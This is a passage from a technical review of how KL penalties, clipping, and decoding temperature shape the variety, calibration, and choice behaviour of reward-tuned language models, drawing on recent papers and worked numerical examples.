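| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or full collapse in accuracy |
| K3 in the loss | That of the opposite KL divergence, token by token | Stable, but less accurate than K1 in the reward |

These results come from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on competition mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored higher with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. The average relative gain was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college science. For Llama, the gains were 16 and 4 per cent. Shah and colleagues also trained models on text generated by older copies of the same models, a common way to save time in large runs. In this setting, both of the stable versions steadied runs that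 were unstable without a penalty. The team measured accuracy, so the results do not show how each version affects variety.

The opposite divergence matters for anyone who tests a model against the formula for π\*. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for a penalty on KL(π0, π):

π(y) = β π0(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a reference model is right 10 per cent of the time and β is 0.05. The usual optimum is wrong about twice in 100 million answers. The optimum for the opposite divergence is wrong 4.5 per cent of the time. For answers of one token, this second optimum is the one that K3 in the loss aims at. For longer answers the match is only approximate, because GRPO measures the divergence on text that the tuned model writes.

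A GRPO model that still gives a few per cent of wrong answers may therefore be close to its own target but very far from π\*. Its randomness need not be left over from incomplete training, but its output distribution is not the posterior that Korbak and colleagues describe.

### Right-or-wrong rewards and imperfect networks

A correctly coded penalty can still lead to collapse if no setting of the network's weights reproduces the optimum. Training then favours whichever imperfect candidate scores best on the penalised objective. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* analyses this problem for rewards from a pass/fail checker.

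The paper gives an example with five possible answers, three of them correct. One candidate model is right 93 per cent of the time and divides its correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model. A second is right 98 per cent of the time but gives the same correct answer 88 per cent of the time. Their divergences from the reference model are 0.44 and 1.22 respectively. The varied candidate scores higher on the objective when β is above 0.064. Below that, the repetitive one scores higher because its five-point advantage in accuracy outweighs the penalty for its extra divergence.

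Lowering β brings the ideal optimum closer to the reference model's full range of correct answers, but it may move the best distribution the network can produce away from that range. If the network can be slightly more accurate by specialising in one solution, a smaller β will favour specialising. The paper's remedy is to minimise the divergence in the other direction, as GDC does.

At the optimum, a tuned model also gives every correct answer a higher probability than the reference model does, so for any prompt and any number of attempts, it must have a higher chance of being correct at least once. If the reference model solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts, it has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success in 100. At the optimum for β = 0.25, the tuned model would succeed in 53 per cent of single attempts and almost certainly at least once in 100.

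*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites several recent studies in which models tuned with a checker did better on a single attempt than the models they started from, but sometimes solved fewer problems over many attempts. A model at the optimum for those problems could not do worse over many attempts. The evidence is limited because some recipes use no KL penalty and the test problems were not the ones used in training. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models sample from a posterior over the reference model's answers.

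### What falling entropy measures

Clipping affects variety even though it does not appear in the formula for π\*. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the ratio of new to old probability, a good token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.012 before the training signal disappears. A token at 0.9 would reach the limit only at 1.08, and a probability cannot exceed 1, so clipping does not stop it from approaching certainty. The upper limit therefore holds back rare tokens while letting common ones grow, which tends to lower entropy. The lower limit has the opposite effect, because it slows the decline of tokens that training is making less likely.

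In 2025, Yu and colleagues' DAPO recipe raised the upper clipping limit to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8 to keep entropy from collapsing. If a KL-penalised run has reached its optimum, its final distribution of answers should not depend on these limits. So if changing the limits changes how varied the final answers are, that variety comes at least partly from the optimiser.

GX-Chen and colleagues cite a broader study of entropy loss by Cui and colleagues (2025), *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. In runs that took no steps to preserve entropy, test performance R and entropy H followed the curve

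R = −a exp(H) + b

with constants a and b fitted to the runs. As entropy falls, performance rises, and when entropy is used up, performance reaches a ceiling of b − a. Cui and colleagues trace the fall to updates that raise the logits of tokens that are already likely. This fits the view that training, left alone, keeps removing randomness.

But a fall in entropy does not by itself mean a loss of useful variety, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also has lower entropy. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the total splits exactly into three parts:

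H = h(p) + p H(correct) + (1 − p) H(wrong)

Here h(p) is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right, and the other two entropies measure the spread within the correct answers and within the wrong ones. Suppose a problem has four equally likely correct answers and 100 equally likely wrong ones, and the reference model is right 10 per cent of the time. Its entropy is 4.61. At the optimum for β = 0.25, the tuned model is right 86 per cent of the time and its entropy falls to 2.25, although the four correct answers are still equally likely. If training had also reduced the four correct answers to one, the entropy would be 1.06.

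More than half of the original entropy can disappear without any loss of variety among correct answers. A curve of total entropy against reward, like that of Cui and colleagues, doesn't distinguish entropy lost because the model gives fewer wrong answers from entropy lost because its correct answers vary less. In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, GX-Chen and colleagues measured the entropy of the valid answers alone, so the collapse they found was a loss of variety among those answers.

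### A measurement that would separate the views

A slightly more general version of the straight-line test for the optimum also catches the other targets and the effects of the optimiser. For many answers to one prompt, a researcher would record the reward and the log-probability under both models, and then fit

log π(y) = c + s log π0(y) + k r(y)

The number s measures how strongly the tuned model depends on the reference model's preferences, and k measures how strongly it depends on the reward.

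| Explanation | s | k |
|---|---|---|
| KL-regularised optimum | 1 | 1/β |
| Optimum of Soft Preference Learning | β/α | 1/α |
| Optimum of the entropy-only objective | 0 | 1 |
| Natural gradient without a penalty, stopped at time t | 1 | t |
| Plain gradient ascent without a penalty | Above 1 among equally good answers | No fixed value |

In the earlier example of plain gradient ascent, the log-odds between the two correct answers grew from 0.51 to 1.31, so s is about 2.6. A penalty on the opposite divergence would instead produce a curve in the relation between log-ratio and reward.

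The test would work best on a task with short answers that researchers can list in full, at least three levels of reward, and the K1 estimate in the reward. Several runs should use the same settings, with some continuing well past the point where reward stops rising. If s stays at 1 and k at 1/β in all of them, training has reached the optimum. That would support the Bayesian and bounded-rational views equally, because they share the formula. If k keeps growing, or if the probabilities of equally good answers differ between runs, the spread depends on when and how training stopped.

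The value of β should be between about 0.1 and 1. At β = 0.001, a right and a wrong answer should differ in log-ratio by 1,000, so the wrong one would be too rare for sampled training to adjust its probability.

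## Whether decoding temperature does the same work as the KL coefficient

A lower decoding temperature and a smaller KL coefficient usually both make a tuned model's answers less varied, but they favour different answers. Suppose the sampling program could apply the temperature T to whole answers instead of single tokens. It would raise each answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to sum to one. For a model at the KL-regularised optimum, this gives probabilities proportional to

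π0(y)^(1/T) exp( r(y) / (βT) )

Sampling the tuned model at temperature T gives the reward the same weight as training with the coefficient βT. But it also raises the reference probability to the power 1/T, whereas retraining with βT would leave that exponent at 1. A lower temperature therefore sharpens the reference distribution π0 as well as increasing the reward's weight. Changing the temperature and changing the coefficient have the same effect only when π0 is uniform, because equal probabilities stay equal when raised to a power.

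The formula is also the optimum of Soft Preference Learning with its entropy coefficient, α, set to βT. Lowering T therefore reduces only the bonus for variety. Lowering β also reduces the penalty for text that is unlikely under the reference model, so a rare answer with a high reward can become the most common one.

In the three-answer example, halving T and halving β from the same starting point give very different results.

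| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, T = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| β = 1, T = 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 1.12 |
| β = 0.5, T = 1 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 |
| β = 1, T close to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

As T falls to zero, the model always returns B, the most likely answer, although C has twice the reward. The average reward rises to 1.23 at T = 0.1 and then drops to 1, which is lower than at T = 1. Greedy decoding would return C only if the developers had trained with β below about 0.91, which makes C the most likely answer. With β above 1.44, it would return A, which is worthless.

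At the small coefficients now in use, the difference between lowering T and lowering β matters less for answers with clearly different rewards. At β = 0.05, the log-odds of C over B are 18.9. Halving T raises them to 37.8, and halving β raises them to 38.9. The difference remains large for answers with equal rewards. If a model gives two correct answers in the ratio 5 to 3, changing β does not affect the ratio, while setting T = 0.5 changes it to 25 to 9.

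### Temperature on tokens and on whole answers

Real sampling programs apply the temperature to one token at a time, which changes the result again. Suppose a model starts its answer with one of two tokens. The first has probability 0.55 and leads to ten equally likely endings, so each of those answers has probability 0.055. The second has probability 0.45 and leads to a single ending.

At T = 0.5, whole-answer scaling squares the eleven probabilities. The single-ending answer gets 0.2025 and the other ten get 0.03025 between them, so its share rises from 0.45 to 0.87. Token scaling squares the first-token probabilities, 0.55 and 0.45, without accounting for the endings, so the single-ending answer's share falls to 0.40. At T = 0, token scaling picks the more likely first token and ends with an answer that had a probability of 0.055, so greedy decoding doesn't always find the most likely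 answer.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that whole-answer scaling and token scaling differ in general. To weight a token, whole-answer scaling raises the probability of each answer that could follow from it to a power, then adds the results. Token scaling adds the probabilities first, then raises the sum to that power. Whole-answer scaling favours tokens with a few likely continuations, while token scaling favours tokens with many unlikely ones.

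Slocum and colleagues also point out that whole-answer scaling never changes which of two answers is more likely, whereas token scaling can. At T = 1.4, one of their DPO model's two-sentence stories about a doctor broke down into fragments of computer code. A high token temperature makes odd tokens more likely at every step, and each odd token affects the text that follows.

### Imitating another KL coefficient by mixing logits

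Someone who has both the tuned model and its reference model can imitate a change in β without retraining. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the fact that r(y)/β equals log(π\*(y)/π0(y)) plus a constant. Multiplying the reward term by a number λ gives

π0(y) × ( π\*(y) / π0(y) )^λ

after rescaling, and this is exactly the optimum for a coefficient of β/λ. To use it in practice, they apply the formula to each token, which amounts to mixing the two models' logits:

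λ × (tuned logit) + (1 − λ) × (reference logit)

At λ = 0 this gives the reference model, and at λ = 1 the tuned model. At λ = 2 it gives twice the tuned logit minus the reference logit. Sampling from the tuned model at T = 0.5 also doubles the tuned logit but doesn't subtract the reference logit, so lowering the temperature is different from lowering β.

The token version is approximate, because changing β also changes how much each token is worth for the rest of the answer. The error is small in the three-answer example. If B and C share a first token, mixing the logits of the reference model and the β = 1 optimum with λ = 2 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.26 and 0.65. The true optimum at β = 0.5 gives them 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66.

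Liu and colleagues compared the method with retraining. In the simplest test, they rewarded a small model for writing summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, and the realigned and retrained models produced similar distributions of length. They then tuned a larger model to summarise Reddit posts with β = 0.1 and used the method to imitate coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01. They had a language model compare summaries of 1,000 posts. The realigned models' win rates generally agreed with those of models retrained at the same coefficients, and both kinds of model did better at some coefficients below 0.1.

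This is some evidence that the formula describes real training runs, since a model whose log-ratios were unrelated to r/β could not replace a retrained one. It is weak evidence about the spread of answers, because two models can have the same win rate while giving quite different sets of answers.

Mixing fails when λ is too large. When a 7-billion-parameter chat model was asked for help making a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0, a warning at λ = 1, and a garbled warning at λ = 10. Mixing also doubles the time and memory needed for each answer. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training a single model to reproduce the mixed logits, and *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) looks for a way to build the same control into one model without retraining or distillation.

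### Sharpening a model that has had no reward tuning

Karan and Du asked how much of the benefit of reward tuning can come from sampling alone. Their target is the base model's distribution over whole answers, raised to the fourth power, which corresponds to T = 0.25. A program can't sample from this distribution directly, because that would require a sum over all possible answers. Instead, it generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version by a random draw that favours versions with higher probability under the base model. After ten attempts, the program adds another block and repeats the procedure on the longer text.

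The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt. The GRPO models had trained on mathematics problems only.

| Model and test | Base model | Low token temperature | Whole-answer sharpening | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
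| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

An ordinary low temperature produces most of the gain. For Qwen on mathematics, it accounts for 19 of the 25 points, and the whole-answer method adds the other 6 while generating almost nine times as many tokens. The GRPO figures for Phi are a poor comparison, since that training run hardly improved the model's mathematics and made its programming worse.

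Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, connect this method to the penalised objective. If the reward is β(α − 1) log π0(y), the KL-regularised optimum is π0(y)^α. Sharpening is therefore reward tuning with the reference model's log-probability as the reward. It helps when likely answers tend to be good. In the three-answer example, it would favour A.

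They also argue that the existing samplers do not reach their target. One of these, *Power-SMC* (2026), is 7 to 40 times faster than Karan and Du's method and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons. It develops many partial answers in parallel and repeatedly copies the more promising ones. When Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 partial answers, only six distinct beginnings remained at the end. A cruder procedure, which kept the four most likely of 16 partial answers after every 64 tokens, scored 70.0 per cent on mathematics with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, against 70.6 for *Power-SMC*. Keeping the most likely text therefore seems to explain most of the gain. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) tries to improve the sampling by running a flatter and a sharper process side by side and swapping texts between them.

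Talwar and colleagues tested the target itself by training models to match it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model's score rose from 75.4 per cent at a low token temperature to 78.4 on mathematics, and from 35.1 to 41.0 on science questions. Phi's score rose only from 41.7 to 43.6 on mathematics and did not improve on science, and the Qwen base model collapsed into answers too short to be useful.

The collapse follows mathematically from whole-answer scaling. At a whole-answer temperature of 0.5, the program from the previous section that writes ten or twenty random digits with equal chances would write ten digits in all but about one in ten billion cases. Token scaling would leave both lengths equally common. Talwar and colleagues argue that existing samplers avoid this collapse only because they don't sample accurately from their target distribution. Karan and Du's sharpened answers to mathematics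 problems were slightly longer than the base model's, averaging 679 tokens against 600.

Sharpening can also harm methods that combine several answers. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, chose each final answer by a vote over eight sampled solutions. When they weighted the votes as sharpening to the fourth power would, the score fell in seven of nine combinations of model and test. In the worst case, a 4-billion-parameter model dropped from 34.1 to 15.7 per cent on olympiad mathematics. A single random sample from the same model scored 21.5 per cent, so weighting solutions by their likelihood worked less well than picking one at random.

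The example with ten endings shows how this can happen. If those endings are ten ways of writing the correct solution, whole-answer scaling at T = 0.5 cuts their combined probability from 0.55 to 0.13. Yang and colleagues reweighted existing samples rather than drawing new ones from the sharpened distribution. With only eight long texts, one can outweigh the other seven, which may have made the damage look worse.

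Several of these papers start from the idea that training with a checker mostly sharpens the base model. Karan and Du found that GRPO's answers were heavily concentrated where the base model's likelihood was highest. If training raises the base model's probabilities to a power, the result differs from the KL-regularised optimum, which keeps the odds among correct answers as they were. It looks more like the drift of plain gradient ascent towards answers that were already common. But their measurement can't show whether training does this, because correct answers tend to be more likely than wrong ones, so selecting for correctness alone would raise the average likelihood.

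### Calibration after reward tuning

If reward tuning only sharpened a model's probabilities, a higher temperature could undo it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) gave an early result that made this look plausible. Large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while an RLHF model built on them looked very overconfident. Raising the RLHF model's temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. That temperature lowers a 99 per cent confidence in one of two options to 86 per cent. Each answer is a single letter, so applying the temperature to each token is the same as applying it to the whole answer.

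The adjustment restores the reference model's probabilities exactly only if tuning multiplied the log-odds between options by 2.5 on every question. By the formula for π\*, the reward gap between two options would then have to be 1.5β times their log-odds under the reference model, so the reward would have to favour whatever was already likely. No temperature can reverse a change in ranking, so none can turn probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 back into 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Calibration is a weaker requirement, since confidence only has to match accuracy on average, but Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause damage that adjusting the temperature could not repair.

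*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) also found that RLHF generally made the token probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model less well calibrated. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced the single temperature with one predicted for each token, because the size of the calibration error varied. They report that this improved calibration by 10 to 50 per cent over earlier methods.

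*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) finds the same overconfidence after training with a checker. Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on competition mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and their measure of how far confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They attribute this to the objective, which they say is best satisfied by putting all probability on one correct answer. That claim is too strong, because any mixture of correct answers earns the same reward. They argue more convincingly that a network that has become nearly certain on its training problems will also be nearly certain on similar problems where its answer is wrong.

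*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning. GRPO improved accuracy more but left the model overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning produced a much better calibrated model. The paper attributes GRPO's result to the model's samples for a question, which hardly differed in confidence even across 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning can only favour behaviour that appears in the samples, so GRPO had no well-calibrated answers to reinforce.

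Temperature scaling is still a common repair, according to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), but it can fail badly. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applied it to the confidence that an RLVR model stated in words on medical questions. The best temperature was about 47.9, which compressed stated values between 0.5 and 1 into a range from 0.50 to 0.62. This temperature can't be compared with the 2022 figure of 2.5, which applied to token probabilities, but it does show the method's limit. Using one temperature for all questions doesn't change which answers the model is more confident in, so if it is as sure of its wrong answers as of its right ones, scaling can make it less confident but no better at telling them apart.

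A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who seems to have given it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributes much of models' overconfidence to this effect. According to the summary in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. No single temperature would therefore correct the model's confidence in both cases.

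Ma and colleagues got better results by changing the training so that the model states its confidence after its solution and earns a separate reward for each. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the model was as accurate as with plain GRPO, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

### Why a temperature of zero can still give different answers

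At T = 0 the sampling program makes no random draws, so in exact arithmetic the same prompt would always give the same answer. But computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and adding this to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

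Each logit comes from many long sums. A server usually handles several users' requests together to save time, and the number of requests can change how the chip splits these sums. The same prompt may therefore get slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. In some models, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. If the server limits how many tokens each sub-network can take, other users' requests can also change which sub-networks process a given token.

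These differences matter only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. Near-ties aren't rare at the precision many models use. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, while the logits of B and C in the three-answer example differ by 0.099 at β = 1. If rounding changes one token in 10,000, a 2,000-token answer has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one change, and everything after the first change may differ.

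Fixing the seed of the random number generator doesn't help, because the differences arise before any random draw. An operator can prevent them with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the load, though this is usually somewhat slower. This variation comes from the server, not from posterior uncertainty or a penalty on information. An observer can't infer the model's confidence from identical answers at T = 0 either, since greedy decoding returns B every time in the example, although B has a probability of only 0.38.

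## Whether models' choices fit softmax choice theory

Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices. But when a language model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, its logits for the letters determine the probability of each choice, and anyone with access to the model's weights can read them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) therefore treats the logits as utilities and the decoding temperature as the size of the random error. This is exact for one-token choices, because softmax sampling is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise, scaled by the temperature, to the logits and picking the option with the highest total. When economists apply the softmax model to people, they have to assume that the noise has this distribution.

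Within a single prompt, any model with a softmax layer satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and ranks the options without cycles, even if its answers have nothing to do with the options. Buchanan and Foster therefore compare different prompts. If the logits reflect the value of the options and not just the letters, the gap between two options' logits should stay the same when the options swap letters or when a third option is added.

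The researchers gave twelve models menus of investment portfolios, each described only by an expected return between 2 and 18 per cent and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) between 10 and 55 per cent. The model had to complete the phrase "I choose Option" with one letter. For seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the researchers read the logits, so a single pass per menu gave exact probabilities. For the other five, which were commercial, they mostly sampled each choice 20 to 50 times. All runs used T = 1 and the full vocabulary.

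### Stable rankings, unstable odds

The models ranked portfolios consistently. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model always gave it the higher probability (monotonicity). When a model preferred A to B and B to C in separate prompts, it usually also preferred A to C (transitivity). The continuity test changed one portfolio in steps, from a version the model ranked below a fixed alternative to a version it ranked above, and the model's preference always switched at some step. Ten of the twelve models also put at least 96 per cent of their probability on the permitted letters.

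They did much worse on the remaining two tests. In one, A and B described the same portfolio, so each letter should have had a probability of one half. The score is twice the probability of the less likely letter. In the other, the IIA test, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than the original two in both return and risk, and measured how much the odds between those two changed. The last column of the table gives the change in odds that would produce the average IIA score.

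| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | IIA | Odds change by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 5.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.2 |

Part of the contrast comes from how strict the tests are. The monotonicity, transitivity and continuity tests depend only on the sign of a logit gap, and Buchanan and Foster first average over both letter assignments to remove any preference for a letter. The other two scores depend on the size of the gap, so they fall when all of a model's logits grow by the same factor, even though its ranking stays the same. Odds that change by a factor of 15 at T = 1 would change by a factor of only 3.9 at T = 2, and the IIA score would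 rise from 0.12 to 0.41.

The scale of the logits is only part of the explanation. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same ranking with logit scales of 1, 2 and 4. The IIA scores were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50, which correspond to log-odds shifts of roughly 0.10, 0.29 and 1.11. Scaling alone would have produced shifts of 0.10, 0.21 and 0.41.

Buchanan and Foster's robustness check contradicts their claim that the preference for a position is harmless because it matters only when the portfolios are identical. They showed each pair of portfolios to the open-weight models in both orders and counted how often a model favoured the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both risk and return, but it happened in 14 per cent of comparisons where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42 per cent of comparisons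 where the two portfolios were about equally valuable. The bias also varies between sets of menus, although their equations treat it as a fixed bonus for the first option. For Qwen 3 8B, the estimated bonus was 0.30 logits on one set of menus and about −1 on menus drawn at random.

### Risk attitudes that depend on wording

To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assume that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ has the value

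V = μ − a(μ² + σ²)

where a is the degree of risk aversion. The logit gap between two portfolios should then be κ times their difference in V. The scale κ shows how strongly the logits respond to value, and at T = 1 it plays the role of the rationality parameter λ. For the open-weight models, this formula explains 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the logit gaps.

All twelve models were risk-averse, with the risk-aversion coefficient *a* ranging from 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio has a return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and another has a return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30 per cent. The fitted formula predicts that Qwen chooses the riskier one 67 per cent of the time and Ministral 38 per cent.

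These preferences change with the wording of the prompt, although the paper's title calls them innate. Two rewordings each lowered Ministral's estimate from 0.0114 to about 0.0043. A more compact layout lowered the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to indifference to risk. Rewording the question can therefore change the measured attitude to risk as much as switching to another model.

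Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to have chosen risk attitudes, training its logit gap on each menu to approach κ times the difference in V. On new menus, the estimate was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. They report that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals. Both lie outside the intervals implied by their standard errors, though the misses are too small to matter in practice.

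An earlier version of the training, aimed mainly at the logit gaps, taught the model a utility but did not make its odds stable. IIA scores fell from 0.92 before fine-tuning to 0.36 for the nearly risk-neutral target and 0.59 for the risk-averse one, partly because the logits were larger. The scores rose to 0.95 and 0.80 when Buchanan and Foster changed the training to penalise position bias and shifts in odds directly. The experiment shows that a language model can learn to follow a softmax rule with a chosen utility. It is weak evidence about reward tuning, where developers score sampled answers and do not specify the model's logits.

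### When a fit only recovers the decoder

Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, treat the decoding temperature itself as the source of bounded rationality. In their model, an expert who expects a payoff of v from buying a stock, and −v from selling it, recommends buying with probability

P(buy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2λv))

They use language models as the experts, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and report that logistic curves fit the models' choices closely.

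Researchers may learn little about the model from such a fit. Suppose the answer is one token and the logit for "buy" exceeds the logit for "sell" by g. The sampling program then outputs "buy" with probability 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)), which is a logistic curve in g/T whatever g depends on. If g is proportional to the payoff, so that g = cv, the fitted λ is c/(2T), which doubles when T is halved and becomes infinite at T = 0. A finding that λ falls as T rises therefore only confirms that the decoder works. Researchers would learn more by testing whether g is proportional to v at a fixed temperature, which they can do from the logits without sampling.

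Huang and colleagues also show how noise can help a group. With λ = 2.5, an expert who expects a payoff of −0.2 from buying recommends it 27 per cent of the time, while one who expects −1 does so less than 1 per cent of the time, so the number of votes to buy indicates how bad the prospects are. Perfectly rational experts would all vote to sell in both cases. In experiments with ball-drawing puzzles and multiple-choice mathematics, majority votes among three or five answers were more accurate at T = 0.5 than at T = 0.

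In the theory, each expert has a separate private signal, but repeated one-token answers to the same prompt all come from the same logits. A majority vote among those answers approximates the most likely token, which greedy decoding returns immediately. Gains from voting are easier to explain when a model writes out its reasoning first, because different runs can then bring up different considerations.

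*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) warns that sampled choices confound λ with the decoding temperature. If a model's logits are κ times the utilities, choices sampled at temperature T reveal only κ/T. For a one-token choice, a researcher who knows T can multiply by it to recover κ. But companies that run commercial models do not disclose all their sampling settings, so the paper describes its estimates as values at a nominal T = 1. It says that separating λ from the temperature would require access to the logits.

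Pechon-Elkins and Chun's data come from 1,855 games among seven models. In the main bluffing game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge. For the five models with usable data, the fitted λ ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. Quantal response predicted new decisions poorly, although these estimates look reasonable. On held-out rounds where the secret number was 3 or lower, it gave GPT-4o-mini's actual decisions a typical probability of 50 per cent, no better than a coin toss. Assuming a constant bluff rate, regardless of payoffs, gave them 70 per cent, and also predicted decisions better than quantal response for the other four models.

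The comparison is evidence against quantal response with particular utilities, not against softmax choice in general. The λ estimates used a utility formula from an earlier description of the game, in which the payoffs differed from those the models played for.

A λ of zero can also be misread. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the estimate was zero for every model with usable data. That would mean the models chose at random, but they cooperated about nine times in ten. They tended to choose the option with the lower calculated utility, and the estimate stopped at zero because the method did not allow a negative λ. The first version of the paper reported a λ of 1.10 for Kimi K2 in this game. The audit found that 78 per cent of Kimi K2's responses were empty because hidden reasoning had used up the token limit, and that the software had recorded each empty response as a defection.

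Pechon-Elkins and Chun also had Claude Haiku play itself at four temperatures, with ten games at each. It bluffed 57, 65, 50 and 55 per cent of the time at T = 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, with standard errors of about five points. They consider the sample too small to support a conclusion. Even in a large sample, the average bluff rate would be a poor measure of temperature's effect. A lower temperature makes bluffing more likely where the model favours it and less likely elsewhere, so the average can stay the same while every decision becomes more predictable. Repeating the same prompt many times at each temperature would avoid this.

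The description of the game had a much clearer effect. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8 per cent of the time with the original instructions, which were the only ones to use the word "bluff", and 65 to 67 per cent with two drier versions. Claude Haiku stayed near 59 per cent. A λ fitted under one description may therefore not apply under another.

### Choices made after reasoning

Researchers can measure a model's choice by sampling many answers and counting them, or by recording the probabilities at the token that settles the choice. Sun and Zhang (2025) prove in *From Model Choice to Model Belief* that the two methods agree on average when sampling uses T = 1 and the full vocabulary, even if the model writes other text first. In their study of simulated shoppers, recording probabilities gave sufficiently accurate estimates with about one-twentieth of the computation. When the answer is a single token,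 one pass gives its exact probability, whereas estimating a probability of 60 per cent from 100 samples leaves a standard error of about five percentage points.

When a model reasons before answering, the final-token probabilities from a single run no longer show how often it makes each choice. Suppose the reasoning favours option A in 60 per cent of runs and option B in the rest, and the final token follows the reasoning 99 per cent of the time. The model chooses A in 59.8 per cent of runs, yet the final token is nearly certain in each one, because almost all the randomness is in the reasoning text. A λ estimated from the final logits would suggest that the model chooses almost deterministically, while one estimated from the choice counts would suggest that it chooses much more randomly.

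Differences in reasoning between runs can also make a model's choices violate IIA, even if every final token obeys it. Suppose the model's reasoning focuses on safety in half the runs, leading to a safe portfolio, and on return in the other half, leading to a risky one. If a second, equally safe portfolio is added to the menu, the safety-focused runs split evenly between the two safe options. The odds of the original safe portfolio against the risky one then fall from 1:1 to 1:2, although they have not changed within either kind of run. Treating logits as fixed utilities is therefore exact only when the model answers without writing any text first.

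Buchanan and Foster tested how four open-weight models chose when they reasoned first. The scale κ rose in all four, though only slightly for Gemma 2 9B, so the final choices depended more sharply on value. The average position bias also grew stronger. For Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 logits, and for Qwen 3 8B it changed from 0.30 in favour of the first option to 1.14 in favour of the second. Estimated risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two.

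### Whether models mix as equilibrium requires

In some games a good player has to be unpredictable. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six recent models, including Gemma 4 31B, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on a version of matching pennies. One player, Row, wants to match the choice of the other, Column, who wants to avoid a match. Each cell in the table gives Row's prize and then Column's, in units of a base prize.

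| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

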